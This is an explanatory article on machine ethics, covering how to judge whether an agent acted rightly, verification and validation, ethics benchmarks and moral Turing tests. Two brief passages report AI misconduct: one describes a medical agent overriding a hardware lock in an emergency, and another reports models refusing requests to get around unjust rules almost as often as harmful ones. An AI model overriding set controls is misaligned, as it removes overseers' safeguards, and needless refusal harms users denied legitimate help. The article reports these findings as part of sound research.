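# Validating and explaining the ethical behaviour of autonomous agents

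## What it means to show that an artificial agent acted rightly

Machine ethics is the study of how to build computer systems that behave acceptably towards people, and how to tell whether they do. It is concerned with agents, which are computer systems that choose and carry out actions towards a goal with some independence from people. Examples include a care robot, a self-driving car, and a program built on a large language model that books appointments and sends messages for someone. The field takes its ideas of right action from moral philosophy and its ideas of proof and testing from software engineering. *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey by Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), dates most of the field's growth to the past fifteen years or so. It lists among the open questions how to make sure that agents consistently meet the ethical standard people expect of them.

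### A patient who refuses her medicine

A robot in an assisted-living home brings a patient her medicine, and she refuses it. She is an adult and competent to decide for herself. The robot may wait, remind her again, or tell a nurse.

Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* describes a simple version of this robot, built on Nao, a humanoid robot from the French company Aldebaran Robotics. An overseer, typically a physician, first enters when the dose is due, the most harm that could follow from missing it, how long that harm would take to arrive, the most good the medicine could do, and how long before the patient loses that good. From these figures the robot works out how far it is satisfying or violating its duties to secure the benefit of the medicine, to prevent harm and to respect the patient's autonomy. Reminding the patient too often or going to the overseer too soon violates the duty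 to respect autonomy. These levels change over time, and the robot issues a reminder once reminding ranks above not reminding under its ethical principle. It emails the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

A learning program extracted that principle from cases in which people had settled the right answer. The principle requires the robot to challenge a refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. For a later robot with more tasks, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, score each possible action against seven duties. In one of their tables, warning the patient scores −1 on respect for autonomy and notifying someone else scores −2. Those scores are a moral judgment, and people disagree about where such judgments get their authority.

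Suppose the robot waits an hour, reminds the patient once, meets a second refusal and tells the nurse. Did it act rightly?

### Four things the answer could mean

Someone who says yes may be making any of four claims:

- The outcome was good. The patient came to no harm, say, and kept the benefit of the medicine.
- The choice was reasonable on the evidence available when the robot made it.
- The choice broke no norm.
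- The robot made the choice for the right reasons.

In 1991, the philosopher Frank Jackson published a case that shows how the first two can differ. Mason (2013) quotes it in full in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*. Jill, a physician, has to treat John for a skin complaint that is minor but not trivial. Drug A will very likely relieve it without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure John completely and the other will kill him, and Jill has no way to tell which is which. Suppose that B is the cure. Prescribing B would then have the best outcome, but Jackson concludes that Jill ought to prescribe A, even though it is the only drug she knows is not the best.

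To see why, suppose a full cure is worth 10, relief 8 and death −1,000. The expected value of an action is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Drug A's expected value is a little under 8, while drugs B and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −495.

Objectivists call an action right only if it would actually turn out best, while prospectivists call it right if it is the best choice given the agent's unavoidable ignorance. Mason sides with the prospectivists but does not think the drug case settles the argument alone, since a determined objectivist such as Fred Feldman considers a case with the same structure and still says that the right action is whatever would actually be best. Ordinary speech allows both uses of "right". Jill may later learn that blood type determines which drug cures and say that the right thing would have been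 B, while John may say that she did the right thing in giving him A.

*A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021) formalises the distinction with a model of a doctor deciding whether to supply an anaesthetic. At one moment in the model she objectively ought to supply it, and at another she objectively ought to withhold it, but she doesn't know at either moment which obligation she has. Given her beliefs, she ought to supply it at both moments, and she knows this. An agent in her position can act on the obligation that follows from its beliefs, but can satisfy the objective one only by luck.

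"Reasonable on the evidence" still leaves open whose standard applies. Mason rejects an agent's actual beliefs as the test, because those could be crazy, and asks instead what a reasonable agent in the same circumstances would believe, how likely it would think each outcome, and what it would consider to be at stake. If the physician typed twelve hours instead of the correct two, and the patient suffered because the care robot waited, the robot's choice was reasonable and the fault lies with the entry. If the patient had told the robot that her chest hurt, and the program made no use of this, the defence is much weaker, because a reasonable agent would have taken it into account.

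Heydari Fard (2018), in *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem*, objects that a choice can be rational and still deserve blame. In the example, a woman whose watch has disappeared suspects the one African American among six strangers in a room because of national crime figures. The inference is poor even as statistics, since a group's share of all crime is very weak evidence about six particular people, and Mason's reasonable agent would not draw it. But the objection could still apply when the figures are sound. A care robot might report some patients to the nurse sooner because people of their age or background refuse medicine more often, and this could be unfair even if they do.

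The third claim concerns conformance to norms, which are rules that oblige, permit or forbid an action under stated conditions. A care home might oblige the robot to offer medicine at ten o'clock, permit it to remind a patient up to three times, and forbid it to discuss her treatment with visitors. Behaviour conforms if it breaks none of the norms in force. An inspector can often check this from a log of what the robot did, without knowing how the patient fared or what went on inside the machine, so this claim is the easiest of the four to test.

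Conforming to norms is also not enough to show that an agent acted rightly. A robot that is permitted three reminders conforms even if it delivers all three within one minute. Norms can also conflict. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (2022) describes an agent acting as a physician with a dose of vaccine about to expire. Regulations forbid giving it to close relatives, but professional norms discourage wasting it. An agent that gives the dose to a relative may have to defend itself against sanctions, and it could have a good defence.

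The classic illustration of the fourth claim is Immanuel Kant's shopkeeper, from the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He charges everyone, even a child, the same price because a reputation for honesty is good for trade. Kant says that his conduct accords with duty but does not come from duty. Likewise, if a care robot leaves the patient alone after her refusal because its battery is low, it does exactly what a robot that respected her decision would have done.

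Philosophers disagree about whether this makes the act any less right. Jackson thinks it doesn't. In a footnote that Heydari Fard quotes, he allows that someone can do the right thing for the wrong reason. Even on his view, the reason is worth knowing because we can use it to predict what the agent will do next. The shopkeeper will cheat when cheating pays, and the robot will start pestering the patient once it has recharged.

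### Verification and validation

Engineers use verification and validation to show that a system is as it should be. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes verification as "establishing that the system under construction conforms to the specified requirements". Validation is checking that those requirements, and so the system, are right for the people the system affects.

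An agent can be verified to follow a code of ethics without anyone having tried to validate the code itself. Dennis and Fisher describe a robot that may have to head off a person walking towards danger. As a test code, they gave it Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which come from fiction and tell a robot to protect humans, obey them and preserve itself, in that order of priority. An automatic search then went through every way the laws could rank two or three candidate actions. It confirmed, for instance, that the robot chose an action that broke the third law only when every alternative broke the first or the second. This verified the program but, as Dennis and Fisher point out, did not validate the ranking against the values of the people concerned.

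Verification could establish that the care robot always emails the nurse when the calculated risk of harm crosses the threshold. Validation is needed to judge whether the threshold is in the right place, and patients and nurses may disagree about that.

### Which agents have to give reasons

*The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics* (Moor, 2006) sorts machines into four classes, which help explain why people don't ask a cash machine to justify its actions. Later writers have largely kept these classes. Ethical-impact agents have moral consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* gives the example of a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, such as a cash machine designed to pay out the right amount. Explicit ethical agents represent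 considerations of right and wrong, use them to reason about what to do, and can resolve conflicts between principles. Full ethical agents, mainly normal adult humans, also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about things in the world). *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) adds that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree.

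A locked dispenser that beeps at ten o'clock is an implicit ethical agent. A robot that weighs harm against autonomy looks like an explicit one, and people expect more of it. *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency* (Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik, 2018) gives a clear account of the difference. An implicit agent meets an expectation because it is unable to violate it. We show that it will behave by showing what it cannot do, and if it does harm anyway, it has malfunctioned, like a toaster that electrocutes someone. An explicit agent can depart from a rule for good cause, as when a car breaks a traffic rule to avoid a serious accident, so a breach does not prove a defect. A robot floor cleaner of this kind would need "a good excuse" if it ever pushed a toddler down the stairs, but the most that anyone can guarantee beforehand is that it will always take certain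 considerations into account.

Moor also asks for a justification because people disagree about ethics. A robot whose decisions match some person's has therefore not shown much, and the reasons it gives are more credible evidence of its competence. Scientific American argues that people will not feel comfortable with such robots unless the robots can cite their principles when asked. This expectation is not universal, since Zhong and colleagues mention justification only in their description of full ethical agents. A justification gives the reasons an action was right, and may differ from an explanation of what led the agent to take it.

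Dyrkolbotn and colleagues disagree with Moor about how to recognise an explicit agent. Moor's approach requires examining the agent's internal logic, which may be impossible to follow in a complex system, so they propose a test that an outside observer can apply. An agent is explicit if some theory of which actions are ethical partly predicts its behaviour, and does so better than any rival theory, and if nobody can guarantee that it will always choose one of those actions. Oddly, the second condition means that an agent counts as implicit once someone has proved that it will always act ethically. So does a machine that merely receives numbers for each outcome and calculates the best total, which puts the medicine robot's status as an explicit agent in doubt. Most of the field uses "explicit" more loosely, for any agent that represents ethical considerations and reasons with them. The stricter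 test is useful because it implies that builders should give a guarantee where one is possible, and that talk of the robot's reasons is a poor substitute.

A robot that can give reasons for its actions is still not answerable for them. Because explicit agents are not full moral agents, Dennis and Fisher hold the developer or deployer responsible for making sure that the reasoning really is ethical.

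### Who is asking

Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) observe in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* that an artificial agent's motivation to behave well comes from its designers, its users and the regulators who keep order in society. Each needs assurance that their own concerns are met. The system also has to be transparent to each in a way that suits their needs, which differ a good deal in the care home.

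The patient is a user. She needs to hear, in one sentence, that the robot is about to tell the nurse and why, so that she can object or change her mind. The nurse is an overseer, a person entitled to check and correct the robot's conduct. To decide whether to step in, she needs to know how long ago the dose was due, what the patient said, and the robot's estimate of how close the patient is to harm.

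People who never deal with the robot can also have a stake in what it does. A resident down the corridor may have waited for help while it dealt with the refusal, and a good answer has to show him that his interests counted too. Some of those affected may reject the arrangement altogether, and evidence that the robot decides well does not meet that objection. A robot might be perfectly competent to choose someone's next meal, as Moor notes, but she would still be justified in preferring to choose it herself.

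After something has gone wrong, an investigator needs a timed record of what the robot sensed, calculated and did. The outcome matters to her even if the choice was reasonable. Like Jill when she learns about the blood types, she wants to know what would have been best so that it can be done for the next patient.

### One action and the next thousand

The investigator's record may settle whether the robot acted rightly on one Tuesday morning, but it is much weaker evidence of the robot's conduct on Wednesday. Likewise, a robot with an excellent track record may still have blundered that Tuesday.

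Testing many cases helps, but it cannot rule out occasional mistakes. If a robot mishandles each refusal with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that it handles *n* refusals without a mistake is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So a robot that mishandles one refusal in a hundred still has about a 5% chance of handling 300 without a mistake.

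The arithmetic also assumes that future cases resemble past ones. Moor illustrates how this can fail with a program that stores years as two digits, which he calls the Goodman agent after the philosopher Nelson Goodman. It compares dates correctly until the end of 1999, then treats new dates as earlier than those of the late twentieth century. No record of its work in the 1990s, however long, would have revealed the fault, but anyone who read the code could have found it. Agents built on language models can also change their behaviour under pressure. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes a medical agent that refused to prescribe an antibiotic without a doctor in a routine case, but overrode a hardware lock in an emergency scenario, reasoning that saving a life outweighed the rule.

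Dyrkolbotn and colleagues therefore expect that the assessment of explicit agents will never be finished. Observers form a theory of how the agent decides, watch what it does and revise the theory, much as people do with one another. Moor, too, claims only that good justifications would establish a robot's competence inductively and for a given area of decision-making. These areas may have to be narrow, since overseers who have seen a robot deal well with a hundred refusals of vitamin tablets still have little reason to trust it with insulin.

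## Where the standard of right action comes from

An overseer needs a standard to judge whether a robot has dealt well with a hundred refusals of medicine. The five main candidates are an ethical theory, the law and professional codes, the judgment of experts, public opinion, and the values of the people affected. All five have serious defects, and some researchers have concluded that nobody can build a test of how ethical a machine is.

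### Five candidate standards

An ethical theory can cover cases that nobody foresaw, and it gives a reason for each verdict. Utilitarianism, for example, requires whatever action produces the most well-being overall. But theories conflict. In the best-known example, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. In one version, a bystander can pull a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. LaCroix and Luccioni, in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2025), note that some forms of utilitarianism recommend both pulling the switch and pushing the man, while Kant's ethics forbids the push because it treats a person as a means to an end. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, found no consensus on which theory suits any given domain.

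Even when two benchmarks use the same ethical theory, their scores may be hard to compare. *Position: Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026) points out that no shared dataset records which principles each theory endorses or how they apply in context, so the benchmarks may test different versions of the theory.

Laws and professional codes have public authority, and people who do the same work already have to follow them. Engineers can also turn them into constraints on a machine. If a program provably satisfies a constraint, it will never enter the forbidden state, and it can report which constraint stopped it from acting. The roboticist Ronald Arkin took this approach to make robot weapons obey the laws of war. But those laws require harm to be proportionate to the military objective, and Nallur wrote in 2020 that no known ethical governor (a module that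 blocks forbidden actions) could determine whether it was.

Language models cope much better with vague terms, but a rule can also be bad. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026), the philosopher Seth Lazar describes an experiment in which researchers asked several models for help getting round absurd, unjust or illegitimate rules. The researchers generated the requests from real cases on online forums. OpenAI's GPT models refused these requests nearly as often as they refused requests that deserved refusal. An agent that takes the rule itself as its standard cannot tell the two kinds of request apart.

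Experts have thought about hard cases and can defend their verdicts. Nallur describes an early medical program that, like the medicine robot, learned its rules from cases. The rules were meant to be acceptable to trained biomedical ethicists. If a patient refused an antibiotic that could save her life, the program advised the nurse to try again. The justification was that a patient who may not foresee the consequences is not deciding with full autonomy. Another ethicist might call that paternalism. Experts' written standards can also be unclear. Models' scores on *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, rose significantly after Lazar's group removed ambiguities from the philosophers' marking schemes.

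Public opinion has a democratic appeal, since a machine that deals with everyone should perhaps not impose the views of a few specialists. The majority can be wrong, however, and sometimes there is no coherent majority view to follow. Suppose three residents of a care home rank what the robot should do after a refusal:

| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Wait | Remind | Tell the nurse |
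| Ben | Remind | Tell the nurse | Wait |
| Cal | Tell the nurse | Wait | Remind |

Two of the three prefer waiting to reminding, two prefer reminding to telling the nurse, and two prefer telling the nurse to waiting. A robot that followed the majority on each pair could not settle on an option, because each one loses to another. In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar give this kind of inconsistency as one reason not to treat a community's combined judgment as the truth. Other ways of combining the rankings avoid this problem, but they can give different winners, and the rankings don't determine which method to use.

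The values of the people affected have a strong claim to set the standard, because those people will live with the result. LaCroix and Luccioni favour this approach. They argue that values are relative to someone, so a developer who claims to have built them into a machine has to say which values and whose. But the people affected want different things. Someone buying a self-driving car may want it to protect its passengers above all else, and a pedestrian will not. Stating whose values the car follows discloses the choice but does not justify it. Even a specification that every party has approved can fail in a case that none of them foresaw.

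### The argument against ethics benchmarks

A benchmark is a set of test cases together with a metric for scoring systems on them. ImageNet, for instance, contains more than 14 million labelled images, and a program scores well if its answers match the labels. LaCroix and Luccioni argue that nobody can build a benchmark that measures how ethical an AI system is. Their argument has five premises:

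1. A benchmark measures a quality only if its test cases come with correct answers about that quality, known as ground truth.
2. Ethics has correct answers of this kind only if there are moral facts, and researchers can use them only if they have some way of knowing those facts.
3. The usual test materials do not supply them. Philosophers design moral dilemmas to have no right answer, and surveys record only what people say they would prefer.
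4. Philosophers disagree about whether moral facts exist, so researchers are not entitled to assume that they do. If there are none, an ethics benchmark has nothing to measure.
5. Even if moral facts exist, an agent may face a potentially infinite number of situations. No set of test cases can include all the rare ones, and some of those carry the gravest risks.

The fourth premise draws on metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims are. Moral realists hold that moral claims report facts that do not depend on anyone's opinion. Emotivists hold that these claims express feelings and so are neither true nor false, while error theorists hold that they are all false.

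The main example in the paper is the Moral Machine, an online game about self-driving cars in unavoidable accidents. Players choose between two outcomes, such as sparing humans or pets, the young or the old, more lives or fewer, or people crossing legally or jaywalkers. A benchmark built from the results would score a car by how closely its choices matched the average response.

LaCroix and Luccioni object that the data describe what people say they want a car to do, and it does not follow that the car ought to do it. The experimenters took care to present the results as descriptive, but several of them have used the data to propose a voting-based system for making ethical decisions. A high score would show only agreement with the people who happened to play, yet a manufacturer could use it to advertise its car as more ethical than a competitor's. Manufacturers also have a commercial reason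 to prefer whatever standard sells cars, and many buyers would not want a car that would swerve and kill its passenger, even if that were the ethical choice.

Dilemmas also make poor test cases because people's reactions to them do not establish the right answer. LaCroix (2022) explains in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem to think about the ethics of abortion, and that it helps because people have fewer settled opinions about trolleys. Most people say they would pull the switch but would not push the man, although one person dies and five live in both cases. Comparing the cases helps philosophers look for the moral difference that explains the two reactions.

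These objections to using the Moral Machine as an answer key are convincing, but the claim that benchmarking ethics is impossible is harder to support. LaCroix and Luccioni take no side on whether moral realism is true, and a dispute about whether moral facts exist shows only that researchers may have nothing to measure. If realism is true, the claim depends entirely on the rare situations that a test leaves out. Image recognition benchmarks also leave out rare cases, and they are still useful even though a good score guarantees nothing about the next picture. LaCroix and Luccioni reply that the stakes differ, since a chess program in an unfamiliar position can at worst lose the game. That is a good reason to require other evidence alongside a benchmark score, not instead of it, before anyone deploys an agent.

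### Which premise each reply rejects

A moral realist can accept that a benchmark needs moral facts and still hold that researchers are entitled to assume them. People are more confident in some moral claims, such as that torturing children for fun is wrong, than in any theory of metaethics. The risk lies in harder cases. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) cites a warning by Klincewicz and Frank that, without a reliable way to discover moral facts, an AI built on realist assumptions may mistake bias for moral fact.

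Another reply is that correct answers don't require moral facts. Unicorns don't exist, but a program can still learn to tell pictures of unicorns from pictures of horses. LaCroix and Luccioni answer that this works because people largely agree on what counts as a unicorn, and that a benchmark based on agreement about conduct would measure social convention. Their argument therefore doesn't apply to a developer who openly claims to measure agreed standards of conduct and says who agrees on them.

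Snoswell and colleagues reject the first premise, at least as a requirement for every useful evaluation. They agree that moral ground truth is generally unavailable except in extreme cases. Following the political philosopher John Rawls, they propose that machines be held to the standard of reasonableness that citizens with different moral views expect of one another. A reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, can give adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike, and makes understandable mistakes. Of the 69 papers they surveyed, 75% compared models' verdicts with a reference answer, and only 15% checked whether the verdicts were reasonable.

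Lazar responds to the problem of rare situations by proposing to look for coherence. If an agent's judgments fit together across many different cases, its overseers have some basis for predicting what it will do in a new one. This does not refute the premise, because the agent may still surprise them, but it means that test results can be evidence about cases outside the test.

In *Benchmarking Machine Ethics* (2026), Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan say they now think machine ethics has paid too much attention to dilemmas. They still want a benchmark, but they dispute the choice of test materials. Dennis and Slavkovik had co-written a 2018 paper that proposed dilemmas as benchmarks, which LaCroix and Luccioni quote as an example of what they consider a mistake.

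### Hal, Carla and the insulin

Dennis and colleagues set out four challenges that any such benchmark has to meet. One of their examples comes from Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon. Hal and Carla both have diabetes. Hal has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will die unless he gets more soon. He knows that Carla keeps insulin in her house, but he doesn't have permission to enter. Is he justified in breaking in and taking it?

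The first challenge is to say what the benchmark evaluates. A machine can judge whether an option is wrong, compare several options, or choose one and act on it, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others. A chatbot makes a moral judgment when it classifies revenge pornography as wrong, and a moral decision when it refuses a user's request for some. Most benchmarks for language models test judgment, so a model could give an excellent answer about Hal and still behave badly as an agent. Developers also keep updating models under the same name, so a score may be out of date within weeks. Dennis and colleagues recommend that testers record the date, version and full settings, save the outputs, and repeat the test to measure how much the behaviour has changed.

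The second is to say how people will use the output. A machine that answers Hal's question gives advice, and Hal decides what to do. A household robot that could fetch the insulin itself raises a different question, because what is right for a person may not be right for a machine in the same circumstances. People may forgive a desperate man for breaking a window but not want robots to enter houses whenever they calculate that the need is great enough.

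The third is to identify the morally salient qualities, the features of a situation that ought to affect the choice. Hal's risk of death and Carla's property rights clearly count. Whether Carla has insulin to spare seems just as important, but the description leaves it out. Existing systems differ widely in which qualities they include. One treats a robot's readiness for work, which governs how often it recharges, as an ethical consideration alongside the patient's good. Dennis and colleagues want machines to give reasons in terms of these qualities, so that someone who disagrees with a choice can still see that the machine made it competently. This is difficult under some standards. Kant's rule against using people as means, for example, gives little guidance on how to weigh a patient's health against her privacy.

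Written test cases also do much of the machine's work of picking out the relevant facts, whereas a real robot has to notice from its sensors that Hal is ill. Snoswell and colleagues estimate that a neatly packaged scenario leaves the model only the last 1% of the work. The figure is rhetorical, but the complaint is fair, because by their assessment only one of the 69 papers gave models a raw stream of information from which to pick out what mattered.

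The fourth challenge is that many cases have no single correct answer. People weigh life, property and privacy differently, and what is acceptable can depend on culture and context. Crowdsourced scenarios and philosophical dilemmas show this disagreement but don't resolve it.

### How far basic competence goes

Dennis and colleagues point out that people considering using these machines mostly have simpler worries. They want to know whether a self-driving car will put safety before speed, whether a medical system will put the patient's welfare ahead of its designers' deals with drug companies, and whether a household robot will drop its current task to stop a child from falling down the stairs. Almost everyone agrees on the answers, and a machine that gets them wrong is unfit for use regardless of how it would handle trolley problems.

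This is a strong reply for most deployed agents. It also suggests scoring agreed and disputed cases separately, since a single average could hide a dangerous failure on an easy case behind good performance on hard ones. There are precedents for separating them. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) describes MoralChoice, a dataset based on the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten rules of common morality, which examines models' certainty in scenarios of low and high ambiguity. Dennis, in *Evaluating Machine Ethics* (2025), lists moral competence as a category of test case separate from value trade-offs, privacy, rule-breaking, and choices between people, animals and property.

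The boundary between basic competence and dilemmas is less clear than the examples suggest. Everyone wants a car to put safety before speed, but a car that always did so would never drive at all. Passengers, cyclists and people waiting for an ambulance may disagree about how much delay a small reduction in risk is worth. The care robot's threshold for calling the nurse raises the same problem.

Human and model verdicts can also match for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* compared human and model judgments on 500 test items, and several models agreed closely with the human majority. But when someone gave a weak excuse for neglecting a duty, human annotators often called the excuse irrelevant to the duty, while model outputs tended to describe the surrounding situation as morally wrong. That difference would not affect the score on those items, but it could matter when someone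 had a good excuse in an unpleasant situation.

### What happens when people disagree

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, measured how models handle disputed cases. They collected posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. After rewording the posts and discarding any that a model still recognised as coming from the forum, they had 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments. They asked a model about each dilemma once for every human judgment of it, then compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts from the model with the share from people. If 60% of people and 90% of the model's answers called an action acceptable, the gap was 0.30.

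The average gap was 0.25 for GPT models, 0.28 for Claude models, and 0.22 for a panel that combined answers from different models. Models matched commenters well when at least 90% of commenters agreed. When commenters split almost evenly, the gap rose to about 0.34 for GPT models and 0.3 for the panel. In these cases, even the best models often kept giving one verdict, usually "acceptable".

Part of this increase is arithmetic. Suppose a model always gives the majority's verdict. If 95% of people share that verdict, the gap is 0.05, and if 55% share it, the gap is 0.45. A thoughtful person with settled opinions would show the same pattern if asked the same question thirty times. A large gap on a disputed case is therefore not evidence that the model's verdict was wrong. The gap matters more for a model that gives advice, because a user who hears only one side may not realise that many people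 take the other.

The reasons models gave are better evidence of narrowness. Russo and colleagues sorted the values in these reasons into 60 groups. The ten most common groups made up 81.6% of the values that models mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. A model that cites autonomy this often may overlook other things that matter in a case, such as a child's welfare.

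Prompting can reduce the gap. When the researchers told models to judge each dilemma using values sampled from those that people had cited on similar topics, the average gap fell from 22 percentage points to 8, and on the most disputed dilemmas it fell from 31 to 5. This shows that developers can steer a model towards the spread of opinion in a chosen community. The study used one Reddit forum, which does not represent the wider public, and its models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones. An agent that has to act also can't copy a spread of opinion, because it must choose one action even when, for example, half of the residents want the robot to call the nurse and half don't.

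### Scoring a range of answers

For disputed cases, Dennis and colleagues suggest that a benchmark should accept a range of outcomes and perhaps also assess the reasons given. Lazar's group similarly counts a response as reasonable if it is both socially acceptable and well argued. In Hal's case, a marker might accept either advice to break in, take one dose and replace it, or advice to call an ambulance and stay out of the house. Advice to take all of Carla's insulin and leave her without any would fail, and people who disagree about the burglary can still agree on that.

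Accepting a range of positions is different from compromising between them. *Meta-ethics and AI* warns that compromise can weaken serious moral constraints. If a resident wants her treatment kept secret from visitors and her son wants to know everything, a robot that compromises by telling him half of it still breaches her confidentiality.

Someone still has to decide where the range of acceptable actions ends, and the five standards are more useful for this than for picking a single best answer. The law excludes some actions, a professional code excludes others, and the people affected can say what they would find intolerable. The standards will not always agree on these limits either, so a benchmark should state who set its limits and on what grounds.

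Accepting a wide range of actions also lets some unfair behaviour pass. If a care robot immediately reported refusals by patients over eighty but waited an hour with everyone else, each choice could be acceptable on its own, and the robot would get full marks. To detect the pattern, a tester has to compare the robot's responses to pairs of cases that differ only in the patient's age. Snoswell and colleagues found that 41% of the papers they surveyed checked for some kind of consistency, across similar scenarios or repeated questions.

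## The moral Turing test and comparison with human judges

To build a benchmark, someone has to decide beforehand which answers are acceptable. Another approach is to ask judges to compare a machine's answers with a person's, so that nobody has to agree on an ethical theory first. The idea comes from Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which an observer exchanges written messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Turing preferred this to asking whether machines can think, because people mean different things by "think".

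### The original test and the comparative one

In *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (2000), Allen, Varner and Zinser propose a moral Turing test, in which the conversation is only about morality. Stahl (2004), in *Information, Ethics, and Computers*, quotes their criterion that a machine counts as a moral agent if interrogators "cannot identify the machine at above chance accuracy".

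Passing a conversational moral Turing test would show that a machine can talk about right and wrong much as people do, but not that it would act well. Allen and colleagues therefore considered a version based on conduct, in which judges read pairs of descriptions of what a person and a machine did, with identifying details removed.

A machine could fail this version by behaving too well. Suppose a nurse and a robot both deal with patients who refuse medicine. At the end of a long shift, the nurse snaps at one patient and forgets to report another's refusal, while the robot never does either. A judge who noticed this could pick out the robot every time, so the robot would have to be rude and forgetful now and then to pass.

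The comparative moral Turing test removes this problem by asking judges whether either the machine or the person is less moral than the other. The machine passes if they do not rate it below the person. Passing shows only that these judges thought the machine no worse than this person in these cases, which is a low standard if the person is a careless nurse. A simple count of cases can also mislead. A robot that is more patient than the nurse with ninety-nine refusals and then ignores a heart attack would still score far higher than the nurse.

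The original criterion also has a statistical weakness, because a machine can easily pass a small test. Suppose judges can spot the machine 71% of the time. In ten conversations they will typically be right about seven times, but someone guessing at random does at least that well in 17% of such tests, so the result would not count as above chance. In a hundred conversations, 71 correct guesses would be very unlikely by chance.

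### GPT-4 against undergraduates

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) tried both versions of the test on GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model long since surpassed by newer ones. They asked 68 students on an introductory philosophy course to explain why each of ten acts was or was not wrong. Five of the acts were moral transgressions, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, and five only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Trained raters picked out the best student answers. GPT-4 answered the same questions, and the researchers used its first answer to each.

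A sample of US adults then compared the ten pairs without knowing that a machine had written any of them. The abstract gives 299 participants, but the analysis excludes 13 who failed attention or comprehension checks, leaving 286.

In the robbery pair, the student wrote that the man had robbed a hard-working person to feed his addiction. GPT-4 wrote that he had violated the victim's right to safety and autonomy, and that spending the money on drugs would perpetuate a cycle of addiction and harm. Both condemned the robbery, so judges were choosing between two explanations of the same verdict.

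For each pair, the judges said which answer or author seemed more intelligent, virtuous, trustworthy and so on, or said they had no preference. On average, they chose GPT-4 as more intelligent on about three more pairs than they chose the student. The margin in GPT-4's favour was about two pairs for agreement and about one for virtue. There was no significant difference for compassion, emotion or bias. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test by a modest margin against the best answers from a class of beginners.

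The researchers next revealed that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked the judges to identify it. Their accuracy averaged 71%, ranging from 58% for answers about starting a fire to 82% for answers about trying on a shirt in a shop. GPT-4 therefore failed the original test. Yet before the researchers mentioned a chatbot, only seven of the 286 judges had guessed that an AI was involved.

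Aharoni and colleagues suggest that judges may have recognised GPT-4 because its answers were better, a flaw in the test that Allen and colleagues had foreseen. In their results, however, GPT-4's lead in quality was larger on moral transgressions than on breaches of convention, yet judges identified it slightly less often on the moral ones (70% against 73%). If quality had been the main clue, judges should have identified it more often on those. They may have relied on simpler signs, since 70% of them said that the answers differed in word choice and 70% mentioned length. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the students' averaged 324.

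### Style and suspicion

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply in the same journal, *Scientific Reports*, instead attributes the high ratings to style. This is plausible because readers may take fluent, formal prose as a sign of intelligence and even of good character. The original experiment cannot rule this out because the researchers chose not to match the answers for length or style.

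Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, came closer to separating style from content. They collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two models in the GPT-3.5 family, which predates GPT-4. Some scenarios had no moral stakes, some were impersonal dilemmas like diverting the trolley, and some were personal ones like pushing the man off the footbridge. Each answer gave a verdict and a reason. Another 230 participants then said whether they agreed with each answer and whether a person or an AI had written it, earning a small bonus for each correct guess. They identified the source correctly 64% of the time in the set with the earlier model's answers and 71% in the set with the later model's.

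The researchers then had GPT-3.5 rewrite the earlier model's answers in one or two short sentences with occasional spelling mistakes. Judges found these answers harder to identify as the machine's, though they still did better than chance. This result is awkward for the original moral Turing test, since shorter answers and spelling mistakes brought the model closer to passing.

Whether style also affects approval is less clear. In the unedited answers, length and typing errors influenced judges' guesses about the author but did not predict whether they agreed, which counts against the stylistic explanation. But judges did not prefer the rewritten answers to human ones in personal dilemmas, and Garcia and colleagues take this as a sign that linguistic quality matters. That inference is weak because judges had not significantly preferred the earlier model's unedited answers in those dilemmas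 either, and shortening an answer to 120 characters removes reasons as well as polish.

Judges' approval was more consistently related to who they believed had written an answer. Overall, they agreed less with answers they attributed to an AI, whoever the actual author was. Garcia and colleagues explain this as favouritism towards other humans. But the judges formed these beliefs themselves, so some may have disliked an answer first and then decided that a machine had written it. Assigning "human" and "AI" labels at random would separate the two explanations. Under either explanation, people's guesses about the source are related to their moral opinions, so the original test does not measure only how well a machine resembles a person.

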